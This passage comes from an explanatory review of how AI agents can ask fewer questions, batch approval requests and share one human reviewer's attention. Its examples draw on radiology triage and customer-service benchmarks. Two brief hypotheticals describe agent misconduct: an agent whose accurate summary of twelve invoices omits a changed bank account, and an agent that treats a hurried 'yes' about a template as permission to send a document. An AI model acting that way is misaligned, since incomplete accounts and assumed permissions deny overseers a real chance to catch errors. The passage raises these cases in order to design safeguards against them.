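The gain also depends on where the scan would have been in the queue without the software. In the O'Neill study it was greatest for scans that doctors had ordered as routine. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* found significantly shorter delays for inpatients and outpatients but not for emergency patients, whose scans were probably near the front already. The largest differences come from lists where routine scans wait for hours or days. In a three-month trial reported in *Advanced machine learning in action*, by Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues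 (2018), software changed 94 of 347 routine head scans to "stat," meaning that the radiologist should read them at once. Radiologists confirmed bleeding in 60 of the 94. The median time to diagnosis was 19 minutes for the scans the software moved and 512 minutes for routine scans, according to *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU*. These figures compare the scans that the software moved with those it left alone, so they do not show how long the same patients would have waited without it, although reviews often present them as a reduction from 512 to 19 minutes.

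Most of these studies measure the time to the report or the diagnosis, but a patient benefits only if treatment also starts sooner. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review from May 2026, cites one encouraging result for blocked brain arteries. With the software, the stroke team heard about the scan 22 minutes sooner, and the time from the patient's arrival to the start of the procedure to reopen the artery was 23 minutes shorter.

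*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore, reports a much larger improvement, but reordering cannot account for most of it. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then reported the same X-rays at least four weeks later from a list that software had sorted. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. It fell by 94 percent for critical X-rays and by 89 percent for normal ones, even though the software had put those last.

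Normal X-rays sped up because the software also helped write the reports, cutting the median time spent on each X-ray from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. Sorting alone would have made them wait longer. The sessions also differed because the radiologists worked from live lists the first time and a saved set the second. Within the sorted session, the average turnaround was 42 minutes for critical X-rays and 88 for normal ones, which is a better indication of the effect of sorting than the difference between sessions. The rest of the improvement benefited every patient on the list, including any whose emergency the software had missed.

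## Asking less often and deciding in batches

Reordering a queue changes which requests wait, but the reviewer still has to deal with all of them. An agent can reduce that load by asking fewer questions or by grouping them so that the reviewer settles more in each interruption.

### Limiting the number of questions

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent may ask only a few questions per task. The researchers, from Columbia University and Oracle, ran eight language models on customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another language model played the customer. It opened with a general request, such as "Find me milks & creams," and was told to reveal details such as package size or a price cap only when the agent asked.

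Without a limit, agents sent an average of 2.84 optional questions per session. The researchers then limited them to one, two or three. Exchanges that the company's policy required, such as identity checks and mandatory confirmations, did not count towards the limit. An agent that had used up its questions about preferences still had to get any required approval.

A question count treats a useful question and a pointless one alike, so the researchers also calculated an attention cost:

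$$\text{cost of one question} = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{r}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v}{10}\right)$$

Here $r$ is a score from 0 to 20 for how easy the question is to read and answer, and $v$ is a score from 0 to 10 for how much it was worth asking. The cost ranges from 1 unit for a clear, necessary question to 3 for an obscure, avoidable one. Scores of $r = 16$ and $v = 8$ give a cost of 1.4 units.

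A language model assigns both scores without seeing the customer's reply. A question gets a high value score only if it asks for information that the agent needs, doesn't have and can't look up, and that the customer can supply. For example, asking whether a customer would accept a particular replacement would score well, while asking them to confirm the only order they have placed would score badly.

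Two annotators tested the cost against human opinion by reading pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they picked the higher-cost conversation as more tiring in 75 percent of their answers. The value score alone did almost as well, at 74 percent, while question length did little better than chance. Pointless questions seem to be more tiring than long ones. However, the pairs differed much more in value than in reading effort, so the test could easily have missed an effect of hard-to-read questions. The annotators also only read the conversations, which is less tiring than answering the questions.

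| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Task reward is the benchmark's score for getting the job done. Judged by this score, the limits seem to do little harm, because agents that asked nothing already earned about 72 percent of what agents with unlimited questions earned. The last column shows only the gain from asking questions. By that measure, an agent allowed one question loses half the benefit of asking.

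The customer also saves less attention once required requests are counted. Each session included between three and four of these, which the limits left in place. If each takes 1 unit of attention, a limit of one question saves 38 percent of the total, compared with 73 percent when only optional questions are counted. A firm limit still worked much better than an instruction to ask sparingly, which saved only 16 percent of the attention spent on optional questions.

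Whether to limit an agent's questions depends on how much users value their attention. Questions after the third added about 1.8 points of reward, on a 100-point scale, for each unit of attention they used. Users who would give up more than 1.8 points to save a unit of attention are better off with a limit of three questions.

### When the limit refuses a question that matters

A limit on the number of questions doesn't account for how much each one matters. Once an agent had reached its limit, the software blocked further optional questions to the customer and told the agent to proceed with reasonable defaults. An agent that uses its only question to ask about a delivery time has to guess later which of the customer's two phone lines has the fault.

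The loss from allowing only one question varied by domain. In online shopping, agents kept 93 percent of the gain from asking, because they could ask about size, color and price in a single message. In the other three domains, they kept between 20 and 35 percent. A limit close to the average number of questions can still be too low for the tasks that need the most help. On telecoms tasks, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, averaged only 1.6 questions per session when it had no limit, but raising its limit from one question to two added 12.8 points of reward, and a third question added another 5.9.

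One remedy is to let an agent exceed its limit when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. This requires estimating how valuable the answer would be.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give agents a rule for making that estimate. The agent compares the result it expects if it acts now with the result it expects after hearing the answer:

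$$\text{value of asking} = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

$V(b)$ is the expected result of the agent's best action given its current beliefs $b$. Each possible answer $y$ has probability $p(y)$ and would change those beliefs to $b_y$. The agent asks only if the value of asking exceeds the burden on the user.

Suppose an agent is 80 percent sure that a user wants to fly from Heathrow rather than Gatwick. Changing a wrong ticket costs 60 dollars, and a question takes 5 dollars' worth of the user's attention. Booking Heathrow without asking has an expected loss of 0.20 × 60 = 12 dollars, so the agent should ask. If it is 97 percent sure, the expected loss falls to 1.80 dollars and it should book. If the ticket costs 2,000 dollars and can't be changed, the agent should ask even when it is 97 percent sure. Asking whether the trip is for work has no value if the agent would book the same ticket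 either way, however unsure it is of the answer.

The researchers tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking whenever confidence fell below a threshold. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned only the alternatives.

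The rule did less well when the penalty for asking a question was large. At the largest penalty in one series of tests, agents that followed the rule scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should do no worse on average than asking nothing, so the agents probably overestimated what they would learn. Their probabilities were also less reliable for diagnoses than for guessing animals, although a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much. The rule also applied the same penalty to every question, whether it was the user's first or fifteenth.

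Zhang and colleagues found that their own version of the rule saved no attention. With three of the models, they also combined it with a question limit, and the questions it chose earned 4.6 points less reward than the agents' own choices at equal cost. But their version measured only how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty, not how much it would improve the outcome. The results are therefore stronger evidence against ranking questions by uncertainty than against the original rule.

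A simpler check worked better. Before the agent sent a question, a second call to the same model compared it with a word-for-word record of the customer's earlier answers and a summary of what the agent had found. The model approved the question, rewrote it or blocked it. Under the same limits, this reduced the attention required by a further 13 percent, mostly because agents asked fewer questions, while reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9. The check removed 20 percent of the questions with low value scores but only 5 percent of those with high scores. Without the record of earlier answers, it removed good and bad questions at similar rates.

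The check also blocked some questions it should have allowed. In online shopping, it treated the sizes listed on a product page as evidence of which size the customer wanted. About 95 percent of the questions it blocked there concerned requirements that the customer had been told to withhold. The researchers then changed the rule so that the model had to cite an earlier answer or a tool result containing the answer, or explain why no answer would change the agent's actions. In tests with three models, reward rose from 40.0 to 45.2. But the change seemed to hurt performance on retail tasks during development, so the researchers used it only for shopping.

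### What simulated users leave unknown

All these customers were language models, which differ from people in ways that affect how many questions an agent needs. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite and put more details in each message. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a customer who states a phone number before the agent asks, so the agent doesn't need to ask the question that the task was meant to test.

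Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by telling their customers to wait for questions, but real customers may volunteer more. When the researchers gave the customers the benchmarks' original instructions instead, GPT-6 Astra's attention cost without a limit fell by 47 percent. With a limit of one question, the memory check raised its reward by 11.7 points under the stricter instructions but lowered it by 2.5 points under the original ones. The limits saved attention under both sets of instructions, so that finding looks more dependable than the benefit of the check.

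Task reward is also an imperfect measure of what customers want. The retail and airline tasks come from the τ-bench benchmark. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), it counts a task as successful only if the final database matches a single correct outcome and the agent has given all the required information. The people in the study by Zhou and colleagues often disagreed with this score. They considered 71 percent of the conversations scored as failures successful, and a third of those scored as successes unsuccessful or only partly successful. An agent that keeps 94 percent of its reward could therefore have lost more or less than 6 percent of what customers care about.

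Even the human participants were playing a role, with the answers in front of them. A real manager may have to find a contract before answering an agent's question, or may misremember its terms. Simulated users are also never busy with something else. The attention cost of a question is 1 unit whether the user is idle or halfway through a difficult calculation.

### Holding a request until the reviewer is free

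In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005), Microsoft researchers Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied a way to choose better moments to interrupt people, which they call bounded deferral. If a message arrives while someone is busy, the software holds it until the person is free, but no longer than a set maximum delay.

The method helps only if busy spells are short. The researchers recorded 4,803 of them among 113 colleagues over three working days. Each person had set rules for what counted as busy, based on computer activity and nearby conversation. The spells averaged 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within one or two minutes.

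A message can arrive partway through a spell, so the researchers expected messages to wait less than these figures suggest. But a message is also more likely to arrive during a long spell than a short one. If messages arrive at random, the published average and spread imply an average wait of about 53 seconds, which is still short enough for most requests.

They then used a week of two people's email to calculate how many alerts would have interrupted busy spells. With a maximum delay of four minutes, the number fell from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to 0 for the other. For the second person, a maximum delay of slightly more than one minute eliminated busy-time alerts about the most urgent email. These figures come from replaying records, so they don't show whether the two people would have worked better. A pause in typing might also be long enough to read an email alert but too short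 to decide on a contract.

The maximum delay should depend on the request. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) treats the choice as a decision problem. In a simplified version, suppose an interruption costs 5 dollars more when the reviewer is busy, and there is a 60 percent chance that the reviewer will become free in the next minute. Waiting that minute saves 3 dollars on average. A request that loses 1 dollar a minute is therefore worth holding, but a request about an advertising campaign that overspends by 50 dollars a minute should interrupt the reviewer at once.

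Someone who has already been busy for ten minutes may well be in a long meeting, so they are probably less likely to have a free moment in the next minute. If the chance is 10 percent, waiting saves only 50 cents, so the 1-dollar request should no longer wait. The delay must also leave time to answer. If an offer expires in ten minutes and takes three to review, the software can hold it for at most seven.

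### An experiment with phone notifications

Holding requests for hours is a bigger step than waiting for a pause. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, tested this kind of delay with phone notifications for 237 people in India. After a week of normal use, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups for two weeks. One group still got notifications as they arrived. The others got them every hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or not at all. Participants could still open any app to check for messages, and each evening they answered questions about their day.

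The table gives the differences from normal delivery in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. The researchers treated 0.5 as a medium-sized effect.

| Participants' reports | Three times a day | Every hour | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | −0.65 | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56 | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Feeling productive | +0.58 | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| Feeling of missing important notifications | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.53 |
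| Anxiety | +0.17 | +0.19 | +0.56 |

Delivering notifications three times a day made people feel less stressed and more productive, although they worried more about missing something. Hourly delivery made them feel less interrupted but had no other clear effect. Turning notifications off made people more anxious and no more attentive, which suggests that reviewers need to know when the next batch will come. A separate route for emergencies might also reassure them.

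The evidence is modest. The researchers examined many outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and they left out the 31 percent of participants who didn't complete enough of the surveys. They measured how productive people felt, not how much work they did. Most importantly for agents, they did not measure how the delays affected anyone else. A friend's message can usually wait until three o'clock, but an agent that has stopped for an answer may lose half a day's work.

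### When a batch saves attention

Batching requests is worthwhile when the attention it saves outweighs the harm from waiting. Suppose twelve requests each need 1 minute of review, and the reviewer needs another 5 minutes to regain concentration after each interruption. Handling the requests one at a time takes 12 × (1 + 5) = 72 minutes, while handling them together takes 12 + 5 = 17 minutes. Batching therefore saves 55 minutes of attention, and is worthwhile if the added delay does less harm than losing that time would.

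Suppose the requests arrive ten minutes apart and the reviewer starts each sitting when its last request arrives. The waits below are sums of the time from each request's arrival to the start of its sitting.

| Sittings | Reviewer's time | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 12, with 1 request each | 72 minutes | 0 |
| 4, with 3 requests each | 32 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 2, with 6 requests each | 22 minutes | 300 minutes |
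| 1, with 12 requests | 17 minutes | 660 minutes |

A single sitting saves 55 minutes of attention but adds 660 minutes of waiting. It is better than immediate review if avoiding a minute of waiting is worth less than 5 seconds of the reviewer's time. Four sittings save 40 of the 55 minutes with less than a fifth of the waiting. Going from two sittings to one saves only 5 more minutes and adds six hours of waiting, so a few small batches are often better than one large one.

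Reviewing one urgent request immediately and the other eleven together raises the total time only from 17 minutes to 22. The urgent request should therefore go first whenever delaying it would do more harm than taking 5 more minutes of the reviewer's attention.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer needs 5 minutes to regain concentration. If it takes 10 seconds, one large batch saves less than 2 minutes and is hardly worth the wait. The calculation also assumes that people review the twelfth request as carefully as the first. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, so a long sitting could save time but make reviews less accurate.

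### One answer or many

A manager can batch twelve requests by answering each one in a single sitting, or by giving one answer that settles them all. If twelve reports are held up by the same question about which time zone to use, the manager can read it once and reply "Eastern." That takes 6 minutes, 1 to review the question and 5 to regain concentration, compared with 17 for twelve separate answers in one sitting.

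The single answer saves the extra 11 minutes because the reviewer doesn't examine the other eleven requests. This loses nothing if the same facts decide all twelve, but if one is different, the reviewer has no chance to notice. Suppose each request has a 1 percent chance of being an exception, and separate review would catch half of the exceptions. If a missed exception takes an hour to fix, the single answer adds an expected loss of 12 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 60 = 3.6 minutes, which is less than the 11 minutes it saves. If fixing it takes 40 hours, the expected loss is 144 minutes, and the manager should look at each request.

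Agents also group questions on their own. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 53 percent of optional messages contained more than one question when there was no limit, and 64 percent did when agents could send only one message. Grouping is an efficient way to collect preferences, but combining a preference with a permission is risky. If an agent asks "Is the blue template all right, and shall I send it to the client?", it could take a hurried "yes" about the template as permission to send the document. The two questions can share a message as long as each has its own answer.

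### How a batch can hide the exception

Suppose an agent asks a manager to approve twelve supplier invoices for a total of 4,800 dollars. Eleven are routine, but the twelfth names a new bank account for a known supplier, which could mean someone is trying to divert the payment. The summary "12 invoices from known suppliers" is accurate but omits the new bank account, the one fact that should stop the manager from approving the batch.

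A better screen would group the invoices by the facts that decide whether to pay them, and take those facts from the accounting records instead of the agent's description:

| Group | Facts behind the grouping | Answer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 invoices, 4,350 dollars | Known supplier, same bank account as last time, each under 500 dollars | One answer for all 11 |
| 1 invoice, 450 dollars | Known supplier, bank account changed on Tuesday | Its own answer |

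The exception should come first, while the manager is fresh, and the "approve all" button should leave it out. The approval should also cover each invoice only if the bank account hasn't changed and the amount is under 500 dollars. The payment software can then hold back any invoice that doesn't meet these conditions, even if the agent put it in the wrong group. None of the experiments above tested these designs, so we don't know how many exceptions they would catch.

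They also depend on someone choosing the right facts to compare. An invoice for goods that never arrived could show the usual bank account and an ordinary amount, and so pass as routine. Opening a few invoices at random gives some protection. If the manager opens 3 of the 12, the chance of finding a single bad one is only 25 percent, but if 4 are bad, the chance of finding at least one is about 75 percent. Random checks are therefore better at revealing that the grouping rule is wrong than at finding one unusual request. If a single mistake would be very expensive, the manager still needs to check every item separately.

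## Several agents sharing one person

When several agents have stopped to ask questions and their reviewer can take only one at a time, the others have to wait. Wang and colleagues, who described the coding agents with questions about time zones and coupons, cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees had already built tools to sort competing requests from their agents. They use their own model, published in October 2026, to work out when each agent should ask and which question the person should answer first.

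### Searching, working or asking

The running example is a manager with several purchasing agents, each buying one thing. An agent doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager will accept. The limit may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it. The agent also has work that doesn't depend on the limit, such as adding shipping charges to each supplier's price.

The model divides time into equal periods. In each period, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of its other work, or wait, even while a question to the manager is open. The manager is available in each period with probability $a$ and, when available, answers at most one question. An agent finishes its task once it has the missing fact and has done its other work.

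Let $p$ be the probability that the fact is in the records, and $\alpha$ the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

If $p$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success, the second 21 percent and the third 14 percent, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't in the records.

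The model has four costs:

- **Delay weight** ($w$): the cost of each period in which a task remains unfinished.
- **Search cost** ($c$): the computing and tool use for one search.
- **Notification cost** ($\kappa$): the interruption when an agent submits a question.
- **Answering cost** ($\eta$): the person's time to reply.

The best policy has the lowest expected total of these costs over all the tasks. The delay weight represents urgency as a constant rate of loss. The model doesn't represent consequence separately, because it assumes that agents never act on a guess and that every answer is correct. It therefore suits a request for a missing delivery limit much better than a request to delete a database, where the main danger is a wrong answer.

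### When only the person can answer

If no search can succeed and the agents have finished their other work, the person should answer the questions in descending order of delay weight. With weights of 4 and 1 and a person who is always available, the total weighted delay is 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. The reverse order gives 1 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 9.

This is a special case of Smith's rule, which Wayne Smith published in 1956 for ordering jobs on a machine. The full rule covers jobs of different lengths and ranks them by weight divided by length, where the weight here is the loss per minute of waiting. Suppose a contract loses 12 dollars a minute while it waits and takes 20 minutes to review, while a yes-or-no question loses 3 dollars a minute and takes 2 minutes. Reviewing the contract first makes the question wait 20 minutes, which loses 60 dollars. Reviewing the question first makes the contract wait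 2 minutes, which loses 24 dollars. The question should therefore go first, even though the contract is four times as urgent. Because the order depends on review time, each request should include an estimate of it.

Wang and colleagues use the case of equal lengths to put a price on sharing a person. They compare the cost of two tasks that share one person, $V_{ij}$, with the cost if each had a person of its own, $V_i + V_j$. When only the person can answer and no other work remains, the difference is

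$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j = \frac{\min(w_i, w_j)}{a}$$

They call this the pairwise price of shared attention. If the person is available half the time, an available period comes every 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 periods on average. With weights of 4 and 1, the person answers the lighter task second, so it waits 2 extra periods. Each counts as 1, the task's weight, so the price is 2. The heavier task adds nothing because it waits no longer than it would have with its own person.

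Each pair of agents sharing a person adds to the loss from delay, so the added loss grows faster than the number of agents. Ten blocked agents of weight 1 form 45 pairs, each of which adds 2. The total loss would be 20 if each agent had its own person, but it is 110 if they share one. A pair adds less when the agents have other work, since the person may be able to answer both questions before either agent runs out of it.

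### How a third task can reverse the order

Ranking by delay weight stops being reliable once agents have a chance of finding answers themselves. Wang and colleagues show this with three tasks that have no other work left:

| Task | Delay weight | Chance that the answer is in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | None |

The person is always available, and one search finds the answer if the records contain it. A search costs 0.01, and a question costs 0.10 for the notification and answer together.

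The first pair is A and B. If the person answers A while B searches, the first period costs 5 for delay, 0.10 for the question and 0.01 for the search. Nine times in ten, B's search fails, and B then needs another period and an answer, which together cost 1.10. If the person answers B while A searches, the first period costs the same. One time in four, A's search fails, and A then needs another period and an answer, which together cost 4.10.

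$$\text{A first: } 5.11 + 0.9 \times 1.10 = 6.10 \qquad \text{B first: } 5.11 + 0.25 \times 4.10 \approx 6.14$$

The person should answer A first, but the margin is small. Adding C raises the cost of the first period to 5.61. Finishing C alone afterwards costs 0.60, finishing B and then C costs 2.20, and finishing A and then C costs 5.20.

$$\text{A first: } 5.61 + 0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 2.20 = 7.65$$

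$$\text{B first: } 5.61 + 0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 5.20 = 7.36$$

The person should now answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed, because C can get its answer only from the person and will probably get it sooner this way. While the person answers B, A will probably find its own answer, so C can go second. If the person started with A, B would probably still need an answer in the second period, and C would have to wait for the third.

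A score that depends only on a task's own details cannot produce both orders. A would have to score higher than B when C is absent and lower when C is present, but adding C changes neither score. A queue that gives each request a fixed score on arrival will therefore sometimes put the wrong request first.

This doesn't happen often. The researchers drew 4,000 random sets of three tasks similar to these and kept the 3,942 in which one of the first two tasks clearly deserved the earlier answer. Adding the third task reversed their order in 80 sets, or 2 percent. It changed which question the person should answer first overall in only 32. Mistakes can also be minor. In the worked example, starting with A leads to a loss about 4 percent larger than starting with B. A simple score is good enough for many queues if it accounts for whether the agent could find the answer itself.

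### Asking early and withdrawing the question

Asking early can suit an agent that still has other work, because it can do that work while it waits for a reply, whereas a search would take up some of its working time.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, a period of delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time. The records contain the answer with probability 0.5, and a single search finds it if they do. The expected costs follow from the paper's formulas:

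| Agent | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent with nothing else to do should look through earlier orders before asking the manager. The agent that still has shipping charges to add should ask at once. If the manager is available, the agent adds the charges while the manager replies. Otherwise, it searches the records and withdraws the question if it finds the limit.

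Asking early is worthwhile only because the agent can withdraw the question. In some agent interfaces, the agent stops looking for the answer once it asks. The total for asking at once would then be 4.00, and the agent should search first. If the agent can withdraw the question, asking early removes 0.75 for delay and 0.05 for searching, but adds 0.50 for notifications and 0.25 for answers. The total falls by only 0.05, while the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent.

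So the option to withdraw questions can increase the number the person has to answer. In wider calculations with single tasks and repeated searches, the option lowered the total cost in every setting, by an average of 1.9 to 6.6 percent. It also increased the expected number of answers in 19 to 40 percent of settings. A company that capped its agents' questions, or judged agents by how rarely they ask, could discourage worthwhile questions.

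How early an agent should ask depends heavily on the notification cost. Wang and colleagues calculate this for an agent that has no other work and can search repeatedly, with $p$ at 0.6 and $\alpha$ at 0.5. If a notification costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. At a cost of 3 it should search once first, at 8 three times and at 60 six times. After asking, it should keep searching whenever the person is unavailable, as long as

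$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

The left side is the chance that the next search succeeds, multiplied by the answering time and waiting that a success would save. With these numbers, the agent should stop after five failures. The condition leaves out the interruption caused by the notification because withdrawing the question won't undo it.

This is a reason to treat an asynchronous queue differently from an alert. An agent can queue a question early and remove it if the agent finds the answer. It should search more thoroughly before sending an alert to the manager's phone.

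Withdrawing a question is less safe outside the model, where records can be out of date. If an agent finds last year's delivery limit and withdraws its question, the manager loses the chance to correct the agent. The agent could log the limit and its source document so that the manager can check the limit later without being interrupted.

### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

Finding the best plan for many agents requires comparing very many situations. An agent with two units of work and at most five searches can be in up to 54 states, depending on what it has done and whether its question is open. Four such agents have about 8.5 million combinations of states, and ten have about 200 quadrillion.

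The Pairwise Coordination Policy avoids most of this by considering tasks only singly and in pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs with up to 2,916 combinations each, or about 131,000 in total. The policy works as follows:

1. Calculate the lowest expected cost of each task if it had the person to itself.
2. Calculate the lowest expected cost of each pair of tasks that share the person.
3. Subtract the single costs from the pair cost to get the price of sharing.
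4. Estimate the future cost of the whole group by adding up the single costs and the prices.
5. In each period, choose the searches, work, questions and answer that minimize the immediate cost plus the estimated future cost.
6. Observe what happens and repeat step 5.

The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack a fact. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy is within a factor of two of optimal when only the person can supply the missing facts.

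The researchers tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, varying the amount of other work, the person's availability and the cost and success rate of searches. They could calculate the best possible policy for every case. The single-task policy in the table makes the same calculation with all prices set to zero. "Always ask" never searches, and "search once, then ask" has each agent finish its other work, search once and ask only if that search fails.

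| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise coordination | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Single-task | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, highest delay weight first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from the single-task policy, which properly weighs searching against asking for each task. Adding the prices saves a further 1.1 percent on average and up to 17.4 percent in individual cases. The prices become more useful as the number of agents grows. In simulations of larger groups, the saving relative to the single-task policy rose from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48.

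Comparing questions only in pairs can hide a shortage of the person's time. Suppose the person is always available and twelve agents each have nine periods of other work. Any two questions can wait until that work is almost done, so every pairwise penalty is zero at first. But the person can't answer twelve questions in the last two periods. A version of the policy that postponed questions whenever its options tied had a total delay of 163, compared with 114 for the best schedule. The policy avoids this if it prefers an answer now whenever its options tie. A reviewer with a free moment should likewise take a question from the queue, even if none is urgent yet.

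The researchers generated the test cases from the same model, so these tests show how well the policy approximates the model's best solution. A company would have to estimate how often its manager is available and how likely a search is to succeed. When the researchers gave the policy an availability that was 0.2 too low, its cost on 144 four-task cases averaged 0.74 percent above the optimum, with a worst case of 10.3 percent. The single-task policy did better with the same error, averaging 0.53 percent above the optimum, with a worst case of 5.8 percent.

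The model also oversimplifies how a busy person answers questions. In the model, the person answers one question per period and is no more likely to be available just after answering than at any other time. Real managers often answer several questions in one sitting, so the agents should have their questions ready when it starts. The policy doesn't provide for this.

### A trial with language-model agents

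Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with real agents, using OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol model for the agents and a script for the manager. Each agent had to compare four suppliers and choose the cheapest that could deliver within a limit it had not been told. It first picked out the current quotes from a list that included drafts and outdated offers, then calculated the full costs. A search returned six documents. If the search succeeded, one of them contained the limit. The others were decoys, such as a superseded limit or a supplier's recommendation.

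Four agents shared the manager in each run, and each of the four settings had ten sets of tasks. The table gives the average saving from pairwise coordination, with the standard deviation across sets in brackets.

| Manager available | Search cost | Saving over single-task | Saving over always asking | Saving over searching once, then asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 2.0% (7.2) | 5.8% (7.9) | 34.8% (12.1) |
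| Always | 1.5 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 45.6% (9.7) |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 2.5% (14.7) | 27.2% (24.5) | 23.8% (29.0) |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 11.2% (27.2) | 11.2% (27.2) | 13.9% (20.7) |

Pricing the manager's attention mattered most when the manager was rarely available and search costs were high. In that case, a search cost 1.5 and succeeded 24 percent of the time. A success saved the agent an average wait of 4 periods and the manager 0.5 in answering time, so a search was worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08 for that agent's task alone. Because this was less than the cost of searching, an agent following the single-task policy never searched.

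But a successful search also shortens the queue for the other agents. If all four agents have finished their other work and are waiting, removing one question saves 16 periods of waiting in total. The search is then worth 0.24 × 16.5 = 3.96, easily enough to justify it. With pairwise coordination, the agents made an average of 3.6 searches per set and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0.

The 11.2 percent saving is uncertain because the results varied widely between sets. With a standard deviation of 27.2 points and only ten sets, a rough 95 percent interval runs from −8 to 31 percent. Most of the variation came from differences in when the manager was available. The researchers also used the model to calculate an expected saving of 9.4 percent in this setting, which is more precise but depends on the model's assumptions.

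The agents made no errors in the 640 supplier choices. They also recognized all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the limit. The differences in cost therefore came only from the order of work and questions, and the trial provides little evidence about agents that misread a document or ask an unclear question, or about people who answer wrongly.

### Answering the earliest expiry first

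In the model, an unanswered question causes the same loss in every period. Many requests instead lose no value for a while and then become worthless. Scheduling research has dealt with such jobs since the 1950s.

J. R. Jackson's rule from 1955 is to do jobs in order of their due dates. If any order finishes all the jobs on time, this one does. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) illustrates the rule with Bob Cratchit, the clerk from Dickens' *A Christmas Carol*, who has a full in-basket and knows when each job is due but not how long it will take. He can still follow the rule because it uses only the due dates.

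The proof works by swapping neighboring jobs. Suppose Cratchit does a job due on Friday just before one due on Wednesday. If he swaps them, the Wednesday job finishes earlier. The Friday job now finishes when the Wednesday job used to, but it's due later, so it can't be as late as the Wednesday job was. Swapping therefore never makes the worst delay longer, and enough swaps put all the jobs in order of due date.

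The rule also works when new requests keep arriving, if the reviewer can pause one review to start another. The reviewer switches to a new request if it expires sooner than the current one, without needing to predict later arrivals. The rule doesn't account for the effort of resuming an interrupted review, so a reviewer might switch only when finishing the current review would make the new request late.

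Some requests have an earlier deadline than they appear to. Suppose a manager has to approve an order by 5:00, the review takes 20 minutes, and the manager must settle a budget question first. The budget question is then due by 4:40, even if the agent that sent it gave no deadline. Lenstra and Shmoys show that Jackson's rule still works if each due date is first moved earlier in this way. Software should also subtract the time an agent needs to act on the answer from the deadline.

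### When there is not enough time for every request

Jackson's rule can fail badly when the reviewer can't finish everything in time. Consider two requests that take 10 minutes each to review:

| Situation | Loss and expiry of each request | Lost with earliest expiry first | Lost with larger loss first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 100 dollars at 60 minutes; 40 dollars at 10 minutes | Nothing | 40 dollars |
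| Too little time | 100 dollars at 15 minutes; 5 dollars at 10 minutes | 100 dollars | 5 dollars |

In the first situation, the reviewer can finish the 40-dollar request at 10 minutes and the 100-dollar request at 20, well before it expires. Starting with the 100-dollar request would needlessly let the 40-dollar one expire. In the second situation, the two reviews need 20 minutes and the later expiry is at 15, so the reviewer can finish only one in time and should choose the one worth 100 dollars.

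In the second situation, Jackson's rule still minimizes the worst lateness, as he proved, keeping it to 5 minutes instead of 10. That would help with a report that is still useful when slightly late, but it is no use for an offer that has expired.

Software can detect a shortage of review time with the same test used for a plant operator facing several alarms. If the reviews due by any expiry time would take longer than the time left before it, at least one request must be dropped.

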